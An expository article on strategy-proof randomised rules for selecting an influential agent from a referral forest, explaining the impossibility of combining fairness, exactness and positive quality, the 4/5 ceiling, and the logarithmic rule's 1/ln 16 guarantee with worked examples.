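# Fair and exact randomised selection rules, and why strategy-proofness rules out having both

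## Choosing one agent from a network of referrals

Some groups pick a winner from among their own members, using what the members report about one another. Academics review the work of rivals for the same award, and users of a social network decide who counts as influential by following each other. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys such arrangements, whose prizes include telescope time, loans and the papacy. In all of them, the people who hold the information are also the candidates, so a member who reports honestly can lose the prize as a result. In the studies surveyed, employees competing for promotion marked down their coworkers, and participants in laboratory experiments sabotaged one another even on dull tasks such as labelling envelopes.

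Game theorists ask whether a selection rule can remove this temptation, and what must be given up to do so. A selection rule takes everyone's reports and gives each agent a probability of winning. In the subject's central result, Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2020) proved in *Incentive-Compatible Selection Mechanisms for Forests* that if nobody can change their own chance of winning by what they report, the rule cannot be both fair (better-supported agents get chances at least as high, in stable ratios) and exact (someone always wins) while guaranteeing anything about how good the winner is. The result concerns one kind of network, which the following example from commerce illustrates.

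### A prize for the best recruiter

Suppose a firm asks each customer who referred them and wants to reward the customer who brought in the most people, directly or through their recruits. Babichenko and colleagues use this case to motivate their model and compare it to multi-level marketing, which *Mechanisms for Multi-Level Marketing* (Emek, Karidi and colleagues, 2011) describes as an approach that motivates participants to promote a product among their friends. Researchers in the marketing literature design payments, but here the firm has one prize and can influence behaviour only through the rule for awarding it.

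A prize will go to one of seven customers. Ruth joined first and referred Hal and two others, and Hal then referred three more. Each customer's count includes themselves and everyone they referred, directly or indirectly. Ruth has 7, Hal has 4, and the other five have 1 each. If the largest count wins, Ruth gets the prize.

But Hal can leave the question about his referrer blank. The firm then sees two groups, one of four people under Hal and one of three under Ruth, and gives the prize to Hal. The same trick works for anyone who accounts for more than half of the leader's count, provided no other group is larger than theirs.

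Much of the earlier work, such as *Sum of Us* by Alon, Fischer and colleagues, scores agents only by their direct supporters. Hal's link is then worth one point to Ruth. If indirect recruits also count, the link is worth four points, and in a large network one link can account for half the total. Babichenko and colleagues say this is why their problem is much harder than the earlier one.

### Forests, roots and progeny

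In this model, each agent either reports an out-link, which is a link to the agent it names as its referrer, or names nobody. A network is a forest if each agent has at most one out-link and the links form no cycles. Forests arise naturally when people join one at a time and each can link to at most one person who has already joined.

A root is an agent with no out-link. Every other agent leads, link by link, to exactly one root, and a root together with all the agents who lead to it forms a tree. The progeny of agent x, written P(x), is the number of agents who lead to x directly or through others, counting x itself. In the example, Ruth is the only root and P(Hal) = 4. The largest progeny in a forest always belongs to a root, because if x links to y, everyone counted in P(x) is also counted in P(y), along with y. Many of the arguments use a star, which is a tree where every other agent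 links directly to the root, called the centre.

M(x; F) is the probability that rule M selects x when the reports form the forest F. For a given F, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder is the probability that the rule selects no one.

### What strategy-proofness requires

A rule is strategy-proof if M(x; F) = M(x; F′) whenever the forests F and F′ differ only in the out-link of x. Such rules are also called "incentive-compatible" and, in the survey by Olckers and Walsh, "impartial". The probabilities must be exactly equal to remove any incentive to lie, because an agent in this model may report any link that keeps the network a forest, whatever the truth is. If two reports gave an agent different chances of being selected, an agent whose true report gave the lower chance would have a reason to send the other.

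The definition covers only an agent's interest in its own selection. Olckers and Walsh note that most models likewise assume agents care only about being selected themselves, and that this fits real behaviour imperfectly, since entrepreneurs competing for loans tilted their reports towards friends and family. Under a strategy-proof rule, Hal cannot improve his own chance of selection by hiding his link to Ruth, but he could still name a friend instead of her as a favour.

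Strategy-proofness has an equivalent form that does most of the work in this field. Let F_x be the forest that remains after removing the out-link of x. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when, for every forest F and every agent x,

M(x; F) = M(x; F_x).

One direction is immediate, because F and F_x differ at most in the out-link of x. For the other direction, take two forests F and F′ that differ only in the out-link of x. Removing that link from both leaves the same forest, so F_x = F′_x. Therefore M(x; F) = M(x; F_x) = M(x; F′_x) = M(x; F′).

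Agent x is a root in F_x, so the probabilities that a strategy-proof rule gives to roots, in every forest, determine the whole rule. For example, cutting Hal's link makes him a root with progeny 4 in a forest whose only other root has progeny 3, and his probability in the true network is the same as in that forest. Babichenko and colleagues define their rules this way, by specifying the probabilities for roots and deriving the rest from the identity.

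The identity also shows, without considering lying, why a rule cannot always select the agent with the largest progeny. Such a rule gives Ruth probability 1 as the root of the full tree. When Hal's link is cut, he is the root with the largest progeny and gets probability 1, so by the identity he must also have probability 1 in the full tree. Their probabilities there would add up to 2, but the probabilities in a lottery cannot total more than 1.

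Less generous assignments have the same problem. Suppose the largest root always gets a probability of 0.6, with ties broken alphabetically. In a forest whose only link runs from x to y, y has progeny 2 and gets 0.6. Without the link, all agents have progeny 1, and x gets 0.6 because it comes first in the alphabet. Agent x must therefore get 0.6 with the link too, or it would gain by withholding the referral. Babichenko and colleagues thus find that the probabilities total 1.2.

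Lowering the figure to a smaller constant c does not help either. Suppose n agents form a chain, each linking to the next, so that their progenies are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. Cutting the link of an agent with progeny i leaves one chain of length i and another of length n − i. Every agent with progeny above n/2 is therefore the largest root once its link is cut, so the identity gives it probability c in the full chain. There are about n/2 such agents, and their probabilities sum to at most 1 only if c is at most about 2/n, which is 0.02 for a hundred agents. A workable rule therefore has to consider how close the progenies of the agents just below the largest root are to the root's own.

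### Measuring how good the winner is

Strategy-proof rules are easy to find if nothing else matters. A rule that never selects anyone is strategy-proof, and so is the uniform lottery, which gives each of the n agents probability 1/n and ignores the reports. To tell useful rules from useless ones, Babichenko and colleagues compare the expected progeny of the selected agent with the largest progeny in the forest, P_max(F):

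Q(M; F) = [ sum over all x of M(x; F) · P(x; F) ] / P_max(F).

If the rule selects no one, the progeny counts as 0. The quality of the rule, Q(M), is the value of this ratio in the worst forest on n agents, in the limit as n grows. A quality of 1/2 would mean that in any large network, the winner has on average at least about half the progeny of the best candidate. This standard is demanding because a single family of networks can reduce a rule's quality to zero, even if the rule does well on all others.

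On Ruth's tree the uniform lottery does not look hopeless. The seven progenies add up to 16, so the expected progeny is 16/7, and dividing by 7 gives a ratio of about 0.33. Now put n agents in one star. The centre has progeny n and each of the other n − 1 agents has progeny 1, which makes the expected progeny (2n − 1)/n. The ratio is

(2n − 1)/n², or about 2/n.

On a star containing a hundred agents, the quality of the uniform lottery is below 0.02, and it tends to zero as the number of agents grows. No forest is worse for this rule, because the centre of the star has the largest possible progeny and every other agent has the minimum of 1. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanism for Influential Agent Selection*, reject the uniform lottery for the same reason: it can give most of the probability to agents with hardly any progeny.

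### Why no strategy-proof rule can exceed 4/5

If agents always told the truth, a rule could reach quality 1 by picking the largest root. Strategy-proofness rules that out, and Babichenko and colleagues quantify the loss using only two networks.

Divide n agents into two stars of n/2 agents each, with centres x and y. While the stars are separate, the two centres are in identical positions, so let the rule select each with probability α. Each centre has progeny n/2, the largest in the forest. The ratio for this forest is therefore 2α plus at most 2/n from the other agents, which vanishes as n grows.

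Next let x link to y. The progeny of y rises to n, while x still has n/2. Only the out-link of x has changed, so x must keep probability α even though it is now clearly the worse choice. That leaves at most 1 − α for y. Selecting y scores 1 and selecting x scores 1/2, so the ratio is at most

(1 − α) + α/2 = 1 − α/2.

The quality of the rule cannot exceed the smaller of 2α and 1 − α/2. Raising α increases the first and decreases the second, and both equal 4/5 at α = 2/5. If the rule gives each centre less than 2/5, its quality is below 4/5 on the separate stars, and if it gives each centre more, its quality is below 4/5 after the link is added.

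The argument assumed that the rule treats the two centres alike. Babichenko and colleagues justify this by randomly swapping agents whose positions in the network are interchangeable before applying any rule. The resulting rule is symmetric, remains strategy-proof and has the same quality as the original. This particular proof also works without symmetry if the centre with the higher probability is the one that links. If the two probabilities add up to s, that centre has at least s/2, and the two bounds become s and 1 − s/4, which again meet at 4/5.

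The ceiling of 0.8 holds for every strategy-proof rule on forests, including rules that are unfair or sometimes select no one. The best achievable guarantee may be lower, because the proof uses only two networks, while a real rule has to satisfy the same kind of constraint across all forests at once. The best guarantee in the 2020 paper is much lower, at about 0.36.

### What was known before 2020

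Two years earlier, the same three researchers had proposed the Two Path mechanism for this problem in *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion* (Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz, 2018). The mechanism picks an agent at random and follows the out-links from it up to a root, then does the same from a second, independently chosen agent. If the two walks meet, the agent where they first meet wins. If they do not, the mechanism marks every agent on both walks as ineligible and starts again with two new walks. If a later pair of walks first meets at a marked agent, the mechanism selects no one.

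An agent can win only in the round in which a walk first reaches it, and then only if both walks pass through it without having met earlier. Its own out-link affects only where the walks go afterwards, so it cannot change the agent's chance of winning. In Ruth's tree, Hal wins when both walks start within his group of four (probability 16/49), unless both start at the same one of his three recruits (3/49 in all), so his probability of winning is 13/49. If he hides his link, he still wins from the same starting points. When the walks start in different groups, one now goes to him and the other to Ruth, and the rule marks them both, so he cannot win in a later round. His probability therefore stays at 13/49. In the true network, Ruth wins with probability 31/49 and each of the other five with probability 1/49, which gives an expected progeny of about 5.6 out of a possible 7.

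In a single tree the two walks always meet, at the root if not before. Babichenko and colleagues proved that no tree gives a lower ratio than a chain. On a chain, the rule selects whichever of the two random starting points lies further along, and the larger of two random positions among n is on average about 2n/3. The rule therefore guarantees a ratio of 2/3 on single trees.

In a forest of s trees, the winner's expected progeny is at least 0.09 · n/s, where n/s is the average tree size. This bound is useful when the largest tree is not much bigger than the average one, and nearly useless otherwise. In the 2020 paper, Babichenko and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a star of n/2 agents beside n/2 isolated ones, where the formula gives a ratio of only about 4/n. The rule itself does much better than the bound in this example, because both walks start inside the star with probability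 1/4 in the first round.

The rule does fail on a smaller star, such as the 2018 paper's example of a star with √n agents alongside n isolated agents. The centre of the star wins only if both walks enter the star in the same round and no earlier round had just one walk enter it. With n = 10,000, the star has 100 agents, and a given walk starts inside it about 1% of the time. A round in which exactly one walk enters the star is then about 200 times as likely as a round in which both do, so the rule almost always marks the centre as ineligible before it can win. The winner, if there is one, is nearly always an agent with progeny 1. As n grows, the ratio of the winner's expected progeny to the highest progeny tends to zero.

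Babichenko and colleagues also simulated citation networks of 10,000 papers, in which a paper may cite several others and its influence is split among them. The largest influence was typically three to ten times the expected influence of the selected paper. This was much better than the theory could guarantee, though results worsened as the number of roots rose, so the rule may work tolerably well in practice. On forests in general, however, it guarantees no fixed positive share of the largest progeny. In 2020 its inventors replaced it with two rules that guarantee at least a third of the largest progeny on every large forest. One is fair but sometimes selects no one, while the other always selects someone but is not fair.

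## What monotone, proportional and exact mean

Ideally, a fair rule would make an agent's probability of selection depend only on its progeny. Two agents who brought in equally many people would then have equal chances, wherever they sit in the network. Babichenko and colleagues rejected this requirement as too strong, because a strategy-proof rule that meets it can give even the best recruiter only a negligible chance.

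### Why progeny alone cannot decide

When n agents have no links, everyone has progeny 1, so everyone has the same probability. If the rule always selects someone, that probability is 1/n. Now suppose one agent, x, links to y. Strategy-proofness keeps x's probability at 1/n. All the other agents except y still have progeny 1, the same as x, so they must also have probability 1/n. These n − 1 agents have a total probability of (n − 1)/n, which leaves 1/n for y, although y's progeny has doubled.

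The same step applies when another agent links to y. That agent keeps its earlier probability of 1/n, everyone else with progeny 1 must have the same probability, and 1/n is again left for y. After n − 1 steps, y is the centre of a star containing the whole group, and its probability is still 1/n. In a group of a hundred, the agent who recruited all the others is selected with probability 1/100, and the quality of the rule tends to zero as the group grows.

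This induction assumes that the rule selects someone when there are no links. A rule that may select no one could start each agent below 1/n and keep the rest for y. The requirement still fails, however, if progeny must fix an agent's probability across all forests of a given size. Suppose such a rule achieves a ratio of at least 0.2 on every forest of twenty agents. If k agents form a star and the others are isolated, only the centre has progeny above 1. The other agents together add at most 1/k to the ratio, so the centre needs a probability of at least 0.2 − 1/k, which is at least 0.1 when k is 10 or more. Any agent with progeny of 10 or more must then have a probability of at least 0.1 in every forest of twenty. In a chain of twenty, eleven agents qualify, so their probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.1. Lower targets fail in the same way on longer chains.

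The induction causes trouble by comparing x, which has an out-link, with agents who have none. Agent x keeps the probability it had in a forest where it was a root, and the requirement gives everyone else with progeny 1 the same probability. Babichenko and colleagues therefore compare only roots. Suppose three agents each have probability 1/3, and x then links to y. Agent x keeps its 1/3, but the third agent, z, no longer has to match it, so the rule can divide the other 2/3 unevenly between the two roots, for example with 1/2 for y and 1/6 for z.

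The rule can be defined without a fairness condition for agents with out-links, because strategy-proofness determines their probabilities from those of roots. Fairness therefore does not restrict how an agent's probability compares with that of the root it leads to. Under the logarithmic rule, the fair rule from the 2020 paper, an agent can have a much higher chance of being selected than the root above it.

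### Monotone

A rule is monotone if, for any two roots x and y of the same forest F, P(x) > P(y) implies M(x; F) ≥ M(y; F). The uniform lottery is monotone because the inequality allows equal chances.

The Two Path mechanism, which selects the agent where two random walks first meet, can give an agent with more progeny a lower chance of winning. Suppose nine agents form a chain of five and a star of four. The root of the chain wins only if both walks start in the chain and at least one starts at the root, because otherwise they meet lower down. This happens for 9 of the 81 possible pairs of starting points. The centre of the star wins whenever both walks start in the star, unless they start at the same outer agent, which gives 16 − 3 = 13 pairs. If the walks start in different trees, the mechanism marks both roots as ineligible, so neither can win later. The chain's root, with progeny 5,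 therefore wins with probability 9/81, while the star's root, with progeny 4, wins with probability 13/81. The chain's members win more often as a group, but most of their chance goes to agents below the root.

"Monotone" has a different meaning in the work on nominations that Olckers and Walsh survey, where a rule is monotone if a winner who receives an extra nomination still wins the prize. That condition compares one agent's outcomes before and after a change in the reports, whereas the one used here compares two agents under the same reports.

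### Proportional

A rule is proportional if, for any two roots x and y, the ratio M(x; F)/M(y; F) depends only on P(x) and P(y), not on the shape of the two trees or anything outside them.

In the example with nine agents, a root's probability of winning can depend on the shape of its tree as well as its progeny. If the chain of five is rearranged into a star, the star's centre wins with probability 21/81 under the Two Path mechanism, because only 4 of the 25 pairs inside the star select someone else. The two roots still have progenies 5 and 4, but the ratio of their probabilities rises from 9/13 to 21/13.

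Outsiders can also change the ratio between two agents' chances of selection. The 2020 paper's exact rule, the interval-sharing rule, selects the centre of a star of four about 2.4 times as often as the centre of a star of three. If three previously isolated agents form another star of three, the ratio rises to about 3.1, though nobody in the original two stars has acted differently. A proportional rule may lower both centres' chances when a competitor appears, but it must lower them by the same factor.

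Proportionality also implies that two roots with equal progeny have equal chances, a case that monotonicity leaves open. Let g be the ratio that the rule assigns to any pair of roots with progeny k each. Then M(x; F)/M(y; F) = g, and swapping x and y gives M(y; F)/M(x; F) = g. So g = 1/g, and since g is positive, g = 1. This holds even if one root's tree is a chain and the other's is a star.

Under a proportional rule, the chances for any two progenies are in the same ratio wherever those progenies occur together. That ratio need not match the ratio of the progenies themselves, so progenies of 10 and 5 may have chances in the ratio 2 to 1, 100 to 1 or 1 to 1. The uniform lottery is therefore proportional. *Generalized Lottery Trees* (Zhao, Ma and Ji, 2018) comes closer to everyday usage. It presents lotteries for online campaigns whose participants recruit one another, and requires each participant's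 expected reward to be at least a fixed multiple of that participant's share of the total contribution.

Literal proportion would be a poor way to pick one winner, even without requiring strategy-proofness. The progenies of the roots always add up to n, so if each root's chance were proportional to its progeny, the centre of a star of 100 among 10,000 agents would win at most 1% of the time. The winner's expected progeny would be below 2, against a possible 100. A rule with positive quality has to favour large trees far more than in proportion to their size.

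### Fair, and fair in the limit

A rule is fair if it is both monotone and proportional. The uniform lottery is fair, while the Two Path mechanism is neither monotone nor proportional. Zhang and colleagues use "fair" for a different condition, which concerns only the agent with the largest progeny. This agent must have the same probability of being selected in two networks of equal size if the networks differ only outside its progeny and if, in both networks, the same agents could have the largest progeny by dropping their links.

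A ratio with zero in the denominator is undefined, so Babichenko and colleagues require a fair rule to give every agent a positive probability in every forest. Taken strictly, this excludes some sensible rules, including any that gives no probability to agents in trees too small to deserve the prize.

A weaker notion, fairness in the limit, avoids this problem. A rule M is fair in the limit if there is a sequence of fair rules, all with positive probabilities, that converges to M for every agent in every forest. Suppose a rule gives the largest root some probability q and the other roots nothing. Choose a small positive number ε, and give each smaller root probability qε^d, where d is the difference between its progeny and the largest. With progenies 6, 4 and 3 and ε = 0.1, the three roots get q, 0.01q and 0.001q. The ratio between any two roots' probabilities is a power of ε that depends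 only on the difference between their progenies, so the modified rule is proportional. It is also monotone. As ε shrinks to zero, the smaller roots' probabilities do too, and the modified rule converges to the original.

Every rule in the sequence gives equal trees equal chances, so the limit must too. The logarithmic rule, as Babichenko and colleagues first define it, breaks ties alphabetically, so the root that loses a tie has no chance of being selected. The rule is fair in the limit only if it breaks ties at random instead, although their theorem's wording suggests otherwise.

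### Exact

A rule is exact if its probabilities add up to 1 in every forest, so that someone always wins. The uniform lottery is exact, but the Two Path mechanism is not. With two unlinked agents, both walks start at the same agent half the time, and that agent wins. Otherwise the mechanism marks both agents and selects no one if the walks meet later. Each agent therefore wins with probability 1/4, and no one wins with probability 1/2.

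An organiser who has announced a prize will usually want to award it. Zhao and colleagues require the total payout in their recruitment lotteries to equal the advertised budget. They argue that if the organiser could pay less, participants would stop trusting the offer and fewer would take part. Exactness also looks attractive for quality, because giving spare probability to any agent can only raise the winner's expected progeny.

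Giving the spare probability to the agents can reward one of them for hiding a link. Suppose the organiser divides the unclaimed half equally between two unlinked agents, x and y, raising each from 1/4 to 1/2. If x links to y, the Two Path mechanism selects x only when both walks start at x, which has probability 1/4, and selects y otherwise, so nothing is left over. An x whose true report is a link to y could therefore raise its probability from 1/4 to 1/2 by hiding the link. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 has the same effect here. To keep the rule strategy-proof, the organiser would have to give x 1/2 in the linked forest as well, and y, the better candidate, would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

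A similar problem arises when a group divides money. In *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008), each participant reports what the others deserve relative to one another. A participant's report may not affect their own share, and if all the reports fit a single division, the rule must choose that division. For three participants, only one rule meets both requirements, and it pays out the whole dollar only when the reports agree. Suppose Ann reports that Bob deserves twice as much as Cal, Bob reports that Cal deserves twice as much as Ann, and Cal reports that Ann deserves twice as much as Bob. The rule gives each of them 2/7 of the dollar and leaves 1/7 unpaid.

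De Clippel and colleagues found a way to pay out the whole dollar when there are four or more participants. They divide the dollar into equal parts, one per participant, and make each participant the "residual" participant for one part. A rule that may leave money over divides that part among the others, ignoring the residual participant's report. The residual participant receives what is left, which gives them no reason to misreport because their report cannot change the amount.

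The same device works for forests. The combined rule draws one agent at random, ignores its out-link, and applies an original strategy-proof rule to the remaining forest. The drawn agent receives all the probability that the original rule does not give to the others. The combined rule is exact, and it is still strategy-proof because no agent's report affects its own chance of selection, whether or not it is drawn. It also keeps at least half of the original rule's guarantee, because cutting one link leaves a tree at least half as large as the largest tree before the cut. A rule can therefore be exact and strategy-proof with positive quality, but by the theorem of Babichenko and colleagues it cannot also be fair.

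### What exactness costs two agents

For two agents, the loss from requiring exactness is easy to calculate if we also assume symmetry. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, call a rule symmetric if an agent's probability depends on its position in the network and not its name, so two agents in interchangeable positions have equal chances. Symmetry restricts roots less than proportionality does, because the roots of a chain and a star of the same size are not in interchangeable positions and can therefore have different chances.

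An organiser can make a rule symmetric by shuffling the agents' names at random, applying the rule, and then restoring the original names in the result. Fischer and Klimm, who credit the result to earlier work on nominations, state that the shuffled rule remains strategy-proof and keeps its guarantee. It also stays fair and exact, because it averages over rules that have the same ratios and the same total.

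The shuffle has to run over all possible names. The narrower shuffle that Babichenko and colleagues used for the 4/5 ceiling can break strategy-proofness, because the agents' reports determine which positions are interchangeable. One example is the rule that always selects x, whatever anyone reports. With two unlinked agents, x and y, the narrower shuffle gives each a 1/2 chance of being selected. If x links to y, their positions differ, so the shuffle can't swap them and x is certain to win. This means x gains by adding a link. Shuffling all names gives both agents a 1/2 chance in either case, and Babichenko and colleagues' conclusion that one may assume symmetry still holds.

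Suppose a rule for two agents is strategy-proof, symmetric and exact. When the agents are unlinked, symmetry makes their chances equal and exactness makes each chance 1/2. If x links to y, x's chance stays at 1/2 because the rule is strategy-proof, and y gets the other 1/2 because it is exact. The expected progeny is then 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 2 = 3/2. The maximum is 2, so the ratio is 3/4.

Without exactness, a rule for two agents can reach the 4/5 ceiling. When neither agent links to the other, it selects each with probability 2/5, as in the proof of that ceiling, and no one with probability 1/5. When x links to y, it selects y with probability 3/5. Sometimes selecting no one when the candidates are equally good lets the rule give the better one a higher probability when they differ.

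The gap between 3/4 and 4/5 applies only to two agents. In a larger group, a rule could select the centres of two equal stars with probability 2/5 each and give the remaining 1/5 to the outer agents, whose progeny is too small to matter. The rule would then be exact on that forest while keeping the lower probabilities for the centres, so this argument does not show that exactness alone lowers the 4/5 ceiling for large groups.

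### Any three of the four

No rule can be strategy-proof, fair and exact and also have positive quality, but a rule can have any three of these properties, as the table shows. For each of the two rules marked "in the limit", there are strictly fair rules whose quality is arbitrarily close to that rule's.

| Property missing | Example | Strategy-proof | Fair | Exact | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
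| Positive quality | Uniform lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Exactness | Logarithmic rule, with ties broken at random | Yes | In the limit | No | At least about 0.36 |
| Fairness | Interval-sharing rule | Yes | No | Yes | At least 1/3 |
| Strategy-proofness | Always select the largest root, with ties broken at random | No | In the limit | Yes | 1 |

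## A fair rule that sometimes selects no one

The logarithmic rule avoids the problem that arises on a long chain when the largest root gets a fixed probability. It gives a share of the probability to every agent who could become the largest root by dropping a link, but the shares shrink as the agents' progenies get closer in size. The total therefore never exceeds 1, however many such agents there are. Babichenko and colleagues first identify the agents who may win, then divide the probability among them.

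### Who can win

We rank the agents by progeny and break ties alphabetically. An agent is influential if it would be the top-ranked root with its own out-link removed. Zhang and colleagues named these agents the "influential set". In Ruth's tree, the set contains Ruth, who has no link to remove, and Hal, who would lead her by 4 to 3 without his link. Hal's recruits are not in the set, because any one of them would have a progeny of 1 against Ruth's 6 without their own link. An agent cannot change whether it is in the set by changing its report, because the test removes the agent's link before comparing progeny.

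Let r be the top-ranked root, with progeny P\*. If x is outside r's tree, removing x's link doesn't change r's progeny, so r still ranks above x. All influential agents are therefore in r's tree, which is the largest.

Now let x be in r's tree, below r. Removing its link leaves r with P\* − P(x), so x can come first only if P(x) ≥ P\* − P(x), which means

P(x) ≥ P\*/2.

x must also have at least as much progeny as the second-largest root, with ties broken alphabetically. No other condition applies, because the removal creates no new root except x.

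The influential agents also form a path. Suppose two of them, x and y, are both below r and neither leads to the other. Each agent has only one out-link, so nobody can lead to both. The progeny of r would then include at least P\*/2 agents from x's progeny, at least P\*/2 others from y's, and r itself, which adds up to more than P\*. So one of the two must lead to the other, and all influential agents lie on a single path that ends at r. The path has no gaps, because anyone between an influential agent and r has even more progeny and so is also influential.

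### The formula

Number the influential agents from the bottom of the path as a₁, a₂, …, a_k, so that a_k is the root r. The logarithmic rule gives r

- 1/2, if r is the only influential agent;
- ½ log₂(P(r)/P(a_{k−1})), otherwise.

Here P(a_{k−1}) is the next-largest progeny in r's tree. All other roots have probability 0. Everyone else's probability follows from link removal, which makes the rule strategy-proof by construction. Because a root must be top-ranked to have a positive probability, an agent outside the influential set is never selected.

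For an influential agent above the bottom of the path, removing its link makes it the top-ranked root, and the agent just below it on the path is still influential. Its probability is therefore

M(a_i) = ½ log₂(P(a_i)/P(a_{i−1})) for i ≥ 2.

Removing the link from the bottom agent, a₁, takes all of a₁'s progeny away from r, so an agent below a₁ with too few progeny to be influential in the full forest may now qualify. If none does, a₁ is selected with probability 1/2. Otherwise, a₁ is selected with probability ½ log₂(P(a₁)/P(a₀)), where a₀ is the qualifying agent below a₁ with the largest progeny.

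In Ruth's tree, the logarithmic rule selects Hal with probability 1/2 and Ruth with probability ½ log₂(7/4), or about 0.40. The winner's expected progeny is about 4.8, which is worse than the 5.6 under the Two Path mechanism, proposed by Babichenko and colleagues in 2018. The logarithmic rule does better on forests where the Two Path mechanism performs poorly. In a forest with a star of 100 agents and 10,000 isolated agents, the Two Path mechanism almost never selects the star's centre, while the logarithmic rule selects it half the time because the centre is the only influential agent.

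### Two worked examples

In Babichenko and colleagues' first example, the influential agents have progenies 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. One tree that fits is a star of six agents whose centre, b, links to c₁, the start of a chain through c₂ and c₃ to the root c₄. If b removed its link, it would have a progeny of 6, c₄ would have 4, and the outer agents of the star would have much smaller progenies. Then b would be the only influential agent, so it gets 1/2.

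| Agent | Progeny | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| c₄ (root) | 10 | ½ log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.076 |
| c₃ | 9 | ½ log₂(9/8) ≈ 0.085 |
| c₂ | 8 | ½ log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.096 |
| c₁ | 7 | ½ log₂(7/6) ≈ 0.111 |
| b | 6 | 0.5 |
| No one | – | about 0.13 |

The probabilities add up to about 0.87. The winner's expected progeny is about 6.1 out of a possible 10.

The second example has a path of agents a, b, c and d with progenies 4, 7, 9 and 10. Agent a is not influential, because without its link it has 4 and the root d still has 6. But if b drops its link, d is left with only 3. Agent a could then become the largest root by dropping its own link as well, with 4 against 3 for b and 3 for d. The rule therefore measures b against a:

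- b gets ½ log₂(7/4) ≈ 0.404;
- c gets ½ log₂(9/7) ≈ 0.181;
- d gets ½ log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.076.

The total is ½ log₂(10/4), or about 0.66, so about a third of the time nobody wins.

### What happens to the missing probability

The rule leaves the prize unawarded with whatever probability remains. In the second example, a is influential in the forest without b's link, so the rule has to reserve some probability for a, which limits b to 0.404. In the full tree a gets nothing, but b must still get 0.404 because its probability may not change with its own link. The probability that had been reserved for a therefore goes to no one.

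A star on its own loses even more probability, since the centre gets 1/2 and no one gets the rest. The rule leaves this half unassigned because the centre could link to somebody else. The centre would then keep its 1/2, and the new root above it would need a share too. If the centre links to the centre of another star of the same size and comes first in the alphabet, the second centre becomes the root and gets ½ log₂ 2 = 1/2, which leaves nothing over.

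Repeating the lottery until someone wins would again reward hiding a link. In the first example, b would win with a probability of about 0.58 if it reported its link, and would be certain to win if it hid the link. The organiser therefore has to accept a draw that selects no one as final.

Olckers and Walsh observe that a rule that must award a fixed number of prizes may give one to a participant nobody nominated, and that allowing the rule to withhold a prize can prevent many such outcomes. The logarithmic rule never selects anyone with less than half the largest progeny. An organiser who can accept an occasional year without a winner, but not an embarrassing winner, may well prefer this rule to one that always selects someone.

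### Why the total never exceeds 1

Because the rule defines everyone's probability by removing links, it remains to check that the probabilities fit into a single lottery. For the agents above the bottom of the path, the logarithms telescope: each progeny in between appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, and cancels. Together these agents get

½ log₂(P\*/P(a₁)).

Since a₁ has at least half of P\*, this is at most ½ log₂ 2 = 1/2. The bound does not depend on the number of agents on the path.

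The bottom agent also gets at most 1/2. This is immediate if dropping its link would leave it as the only influential agent. If a₀ would also be influential, then a₀ has at least half the progeny of a₁, so ½ log₂(P(a₁)/P(a₀)) is at most 1/2. The two parts therefore add up to at most 1.

A similar argument shows that the rule selects someone at least half the time. For this we need a lower bound on the bottom agent's share:

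M(a₁) ≥ ½ log₂(2P(a₁)/P\*).

If a₁ gets 1/2, the bound holds because P(a₁) is at most P\*. Otherwise, some a₀ becomes influential once a₁ drops its link. Since a₀ ranks above the second-largest root, only the progeny that r would have retained kept it out of the influential set in the full forest. So P(a₀) ≤ P\*/2, which gives the bound. When we add the other agents' shares, P(a₁) cancels, and the total is at least ½ log₂ 2 = 1/2.

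### The guarantee of 1/ln 16

The rule selects someone at least half the time, and the winner has at least half the largest progeny, so the quality ratio is at least 1/4. This estimate assumes every winner has the minimum progeny, but many have much more. Babichenko and colleagues get a better figure by replacing the logarithms with integrals.

If the root is the only influential agent, it wins with probability 1/2 and the ratio is 1/2. Suppose instead that there are at least two influential agents. For each agent above the bottom,

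P(a_i) · log₂(P(a_i)/P(a_{i−1})) = (1/ln 2) ∫ P(a_i)/z dz,

where z runs from P(a_{i−1}) to P(a_i). Over this range z never exceeds P(a_i), so the integrand is at least 1 and the integral is at least P(a_i) − P(a_{i−1}). When we add these differences along the path, they telescope just as the logarithms did. The agents above the bottom therefore contribute at least

(P\* − P(a₁)) / (2 ln 2)

to the winner's expected progeny. The bottom agent contributes at least ½ P(a₁) log₂(2P(a₁)/P\*), by the lower bound on its share. Write t for P(a₁)/P\*, which lies between 1/2 and 1. Dividing everything by P\* gives

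Q(M; F) ≥ [1 − t + t ln(2t)] / (2 ln 2).

The derivative of the expression in brackets is ln(2t), which is never negative in this range, so the expression is smallest at t = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The ratio is therefore at least

1/(4 ln 2) = 1/ln 16 ≈ 0.36.

No sharper analysis can raise this figure. In a chain of 1,000 agents where the 501st from the bottom has one extra recruit, the 500th agent has progeny 500, the 501st has 502, and the agents above have 503, 504 and so on up to 1,001. The 501st is the lowest influential agent. If it dropped its link, the root would be left with 499 and the 500th agent would become influential, so the rule selects the 501st with probability only ½ log₂(502/500), or about 0.003. The rule selects someone just over half the time, and the ratio is about 0.361. Longer chains built the same way bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1/ln 16.

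A better guarantee therefore requires a different rule. *Incentive-Compatible Selection for One or Two Influentials* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) presents one such rule, a variant with a free parameter, for agents who can hide links but not add them. For agents who can do both, 0.36 is still far below the ceiling of 4/5.

### Testing the claim of fairness

The rule is monotone, because the largest root gets a positive probability and all other roots get 0. For proportionality in the limit, Babichenko and colleagues rely on the approximation by powers of a small number ε described earlier, in which a root with progeny P gets

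M(r) · ε^(P\* − P),

where M(r) is the logarithmic rule's probability for the largest root.

The argument works as long as one root is strictly the largest. If several roots tie, the alphabetical order gives one of them 1/2 and the others 0, which violates proportionality. The approximating rules instead give every tied root 1/2, however small ε is, because each has exponent P\* − P = 0. With n unlinked agents, everyone is tied and the probabilities add up to n/2.

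We can repair the rule by drawing the tie-breaking order at random, independently of the reports. The rule is strategy-proof and guarantees 1/ln 16 for any fixed order, and averaging over all orders preserves both properties. Fischer and Klimm describe the same technique, in which names are shuffled.

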